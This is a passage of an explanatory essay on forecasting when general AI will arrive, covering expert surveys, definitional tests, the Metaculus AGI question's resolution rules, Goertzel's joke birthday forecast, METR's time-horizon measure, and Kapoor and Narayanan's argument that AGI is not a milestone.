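Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the table suggests that people surveyed at a conference on general AI would give early dates. After the correction, every group but the last still prefers dates about twenty years away. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, suggested that people with no idea when something will happen say ten to fifty years, because anything sooner seems unrealistic and anything later overconfident. If so, the preference for twenty years reflects how people guess more than what they know about AI.

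Better definitions would not completely solve this problem. Armstrong and Sotala thought that goals requiring new ideas were much harder to predict than goals requiring only hard work. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis. Everyone knew exactly what would count as a proof, but mathematicians rarely tried to predict when one would arrive, and the problem's age suggested to Armstrong and Sotala that it probably wasn't about to be solved. It was proved fourteen years later. A precise description lets people check a forecast afterwards, but it doesn't help them predict when the event will happen.

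### How wording moves the date

Nils Nilsson, the AI pioneer whose goal Adams and colleagues adopted for their roadmap, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which a machine passes if it can do the jobs that people do for pay. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares it with the coffee test and a test in which a robot takes a university degree, and ranks Nilsson's as the most demanding. As of November 2026, maraoz had not marked any of the three as passed.

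Nilsson's test needs more detail before anyone can forecast when a machine will pass it. Muehlhauser showed how much detail such a test can need when he made "high-level machine intelligence", a phrase from earlier surveys, more precise. His definition requires a machine to do 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, at least as well as the median worker in each, after at most six months of training, and at no more than 10,000 times the cost of the worker.

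Anyone can change those numbers. Muehlhauser suggested that a person interested in the job market might ask for 70% of occupations at human cost. Such changes can move the forecast date by years. If a machine just meets the limit of 10,000 times the worker's cost, and its cost halves every year, it will take about thirteen more years to become as cheap as the worker, although it could do the work all along. Two forecasters who expect the same technological progress could therefore give dates about thirteen years apart because they chose different cost limits.

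Real surveys show similar gaps. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Muehlhauser reports that the median date for a 50% chance of this was 2050. The mean was 2072, because a few scientists gave very late dates. In the largest surveys, run since 2016, Grace and others asked about two events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares the latest two surveys.

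| Event | Even-odds date, 2022 survey | Even-odds date, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence) | 2060 | 2047 |
| The same for every occupation (full automation of labour) | 2164 | 2116 |

Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap between the two rows to adoption, because full automation requires companies to adopt the machines as well as the ability to build them. But Grace's question was only about whether such machines could be built. Perhaps many respondents expected a question about adoption and answered that instead. Or perhaps they thought of nurses and judges when they read "occupation" and of spreadsheets when they read "task".

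Sarma and colleagues also found that the way a question is asked can shift forecasts of the same event by ten to fifteen years. People tend to give later dates when asked how likely the event is within a certain number of years than when asked for the year by which it has a 50% chance of happening, and even a perfect definition of the event would not remove this difference.

The table also shows that both dates became much earlier between surveys only a year apart. Sarma and colleagues found the same shift in prediction markets and in models that extrapolate from computing power. They take this agreement seriously, but they also consider it a serious weakness of the field that forecasters have hardly any forecasts with known outcomes by which to judge their methods.

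### How Metaculus settles a question

A forecast needs rules for settling it. In January 2020, a user named Anthony opened a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first AGI would arrive, and he wrote rules that tied the term to established tests. The question now has a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four requirements.

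| Requirement | Closest result by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner contest's silver prize | GPT-4.5 won five-minute games in 2025 |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions | 91.3% on WinoGrande |
| Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 reportedly reached it |
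| Learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and controls, and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | None reported by February 2026 |

In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, credited GPT-4.5 with meeting the conversation milestone, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT. By his count, only the video game remained.

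Anthony's rules require one system to do all four things, but Mollick's three successes came from three different systems. The system must also be unified, for example by being able to explain its answers to the SAT questions, which rules out a set of narrow programs with a switch between them. GPT-3 also fell just short of 90% on the standard Winograd set. The SAT rule allows fewer than ten of the exams in the training data, and outsiders can't check how many a company's model was trained on.

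The Loebner requirement is the most problematic because the contest never awarded its silver medal and no longer takes place. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". When Metaculus's administrators considered what a silver-medal test would look like, they took into account that judges in earlier contests had asked chatbots Winograd questions. This suggests that the test would have sharper judges than the undergraduates who chose GPT-4.5.

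Anthony's rules cover such disputes. Somebody can settle the question by demonstrating a system, or its developers can state credibly that it meets the requirements. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote. The official date is then the day somebody first described the system's abilities in public, which may be long before the vote. OpenAI and Microsoft also turned to a panel, but theirs would have had to decide what AGI is, while Anthony's would only have to decide whether a machine had explored 24 rooms or whether a conversation was hard enough.

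The question was still open in mid-2026, when Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that it would resolve between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The median date was 3 September 2027, only six weeks earlier than in October 2025. Over the same months, the median for a stricter question about general AI, which also requires skill with a robot, moved from June 2033 to November 2030. Forecasters had evidently become much more impressed by AI in general, but they did not expect the easier question to resolve much sooner.

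One possible reason is that nobody has much to gain from teaching a leading model to play *Montezuma's Revenge* under Anthony's conditions. A company that wanted to could probably train an existing language model on the game, and one network would then do all four things. That would meet the requirement for a single unified system, but it would be little evidence that the model could learn a game its developers hadn't chosen. The question is therefore good to forecast, since it will probably be resolved, but it is a poor guide to when general AI will arrive.

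### The eighth of December

At a 2018 conference in Prague, the organisers asked speakers for the date of human-level AI. Goertzel answered 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, joking that he would delay it until then "just to have a great birthday party". Robitzski (2018), in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, warned readers that some of the answers were jokes. In the same article, Goertzel gave his serious view that human-level AI was less than ten years away.

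The joke is still a useful example because it gives a date but no event to check. In early December 2026, with the party almost due, it isn't clear what would make the forecast right. Jensen Huang could say it came true early, and the ARC Prize Foundation could say it is about to fail. *Money for nothing* (Buck, 2026), a newspaper column written with the help of an AI, would rule out any current system because it holds that general intelligence requires wanting things and being able to refuse work. Nothing observed on 8 December could settle these disagreements.

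Goertzel probably doesn't think general AI has arrived, since he wrote in January 2026 that "we're not there yet" (*Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*). He has also changed his forecast date. *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* (Al-Sibai) reported that he told an earlier conference in Panama that human-level AI would most likely come in 2029 or 2030, though possibly as soon as 2027.

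Other speakers in Prague were vaguer about the date. The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley answered "between 20 and 2,000 years", a range that hardly anyone now alive will live to see proved wrong. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is much easier to check than either. Armstrong and Sotala use it as an example of a prediction that can be checked as stated. It gives no exact day, but it names an event, and Kurzweil and Kapor have since agreed on the rules.

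Armstrong and Sotala recommend rewriting vaguer predictions until part of them can be checked, even if the people who made them would object. Goertzel's joke could become "by 8 December 2026 a machine will pass Nilsson's employment test", which looks certain to fail, or "a machine will pass a Turing test", which had already happened. The date doesn't help a reader choose between these versions.

### Hours instead of a finish line

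Another approach measures something that keeps growing, with no final event. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI systems, uses the length of the tasks a system can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Then it has the AI attempt each task several times and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people took. The chance falls as tasks get longer, and the length at which it reaches 50% is the system's time horizon.

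The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half for any value of *b*. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

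A horizon of 27 hours means that the model fails half the time on tasks that take a human 27 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours or can be left alone for that long. For illustration, suppose that *b* is 1.

| Chance of success | Length of task, if the horizon is 27 hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 95% | about 85 minutes |
| 99% | about 16 minutes |

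A business that needs its agent to be right nearly every time would care about the bottom rows of the table, where the tasks are still short.

Even so, the measure produces forecasts that people can check within a year. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to reconsider their plans once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. If "several weeks" means at least 80 working hours, AI would reach that point in about May 2027 at METR's rate of doubling. At the slower rate METR estimated in early 2025, one doubling every seven months, it would do so in about October 2027.

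The figures are comparable only if the tasks stay the same. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours in February 2026 (akimakimov, 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*), but the models of November faced new, harder tasks, so that estimate can't be compared with November's 27 hours. Comparing the two would give a doubling time of about ten months, nearly three times as long as METR's figure. METR had to replace its tasks because models were becoming too capable for them, and each replacement costs more than the last because each new task takes days of paid work by skilled people.

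Models released at the same time can also differ a lot. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6 and had a horizon of only 6.5 hours, slightly less than its predecessor. A trend through the best models is much smoother than the progress of any one company.

The most important limit is the kind of task. METR's best data come from software work with checkable answers, and a system could have a time horizon of a year on such work without being able to look after a child for an afternoon. METR has begun to study tasks that are harder to score, and found improvement there too. But time horizons generally measure depth in one area, and extending the trend line doesn't make them a measure of breadth. Also, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Once a machine does better work than a person, the time the person takes is no longer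 a good guide to how hard the task is for the machine.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no level of ability will bring sudden effects when a system crosses it. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see whether the first bomb had exploded, and its existence changed international politics at once. If a company announces AGI, the effect on the economy will depend on products, training, laws and changes in how people organise their work, which usually take decades. In their view, whether a system is transformative depends on what people later do with it, so they could call it AGI only in retrospect.

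They therefore think the many definitions are a symptom of a deeper problem that a better definition wouldn't fix. People care about AGI because of its supposed effects, but a definition has to describe the machine, and the machine's abilities don't determine those effects.

Muehlhauser argued in 2016 that, whatever share of occupations someone chooses as the threshold, a machine will probably be far better than people at most of them by the time it masters the last one needed. If the threshold is 95%, nothing special will happen between 94% and 95%, and the effects of AI will have been building up for years before anyone declares that the threshold has been reached.

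The most serious reply concerns AI research. A hospital may take ten years to change how it works, but an AI company can use its own model on the day it finishes training. If that model speeds up work on the next one, a modest gain in ability could quickly lead to large ones. Muehlhauser allowed for this possibility, and Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant warning sign of sudden jumps. They propose that planners reconsider their plans when AI does more than half of that research. This threshold would matter even if no hospital had changed anything. But it is a milestone for only one kind of work, so Kapoor and Narayanan could accept it without accepting AGI as a milestone.

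Sarma and colleagues also recommend using different evidence for different decisions. Governments should base security measures on what AI systems can do, because attackers can use a capability before the rest of the economy adopts it. Governments can base help for workers on what happens to jobs. Here Sarma and colleagues concede much of Kapoor and Narayanan's case, since a single date for AGI would be the wrong signal for both decisions.

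One way to test the broader claim is to see what share of the US population has a job five years after AGI arrives, which Metaculus users have forecast. Only 28 people had answered by mid-2026, but their median was 39.7%, compared with nearly 60% today. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument implies that employment won't fall that far so quickly. If it has hardly changed after five years, that would be good evidence that they were right. But people would first have to agree on when AGI arrived.
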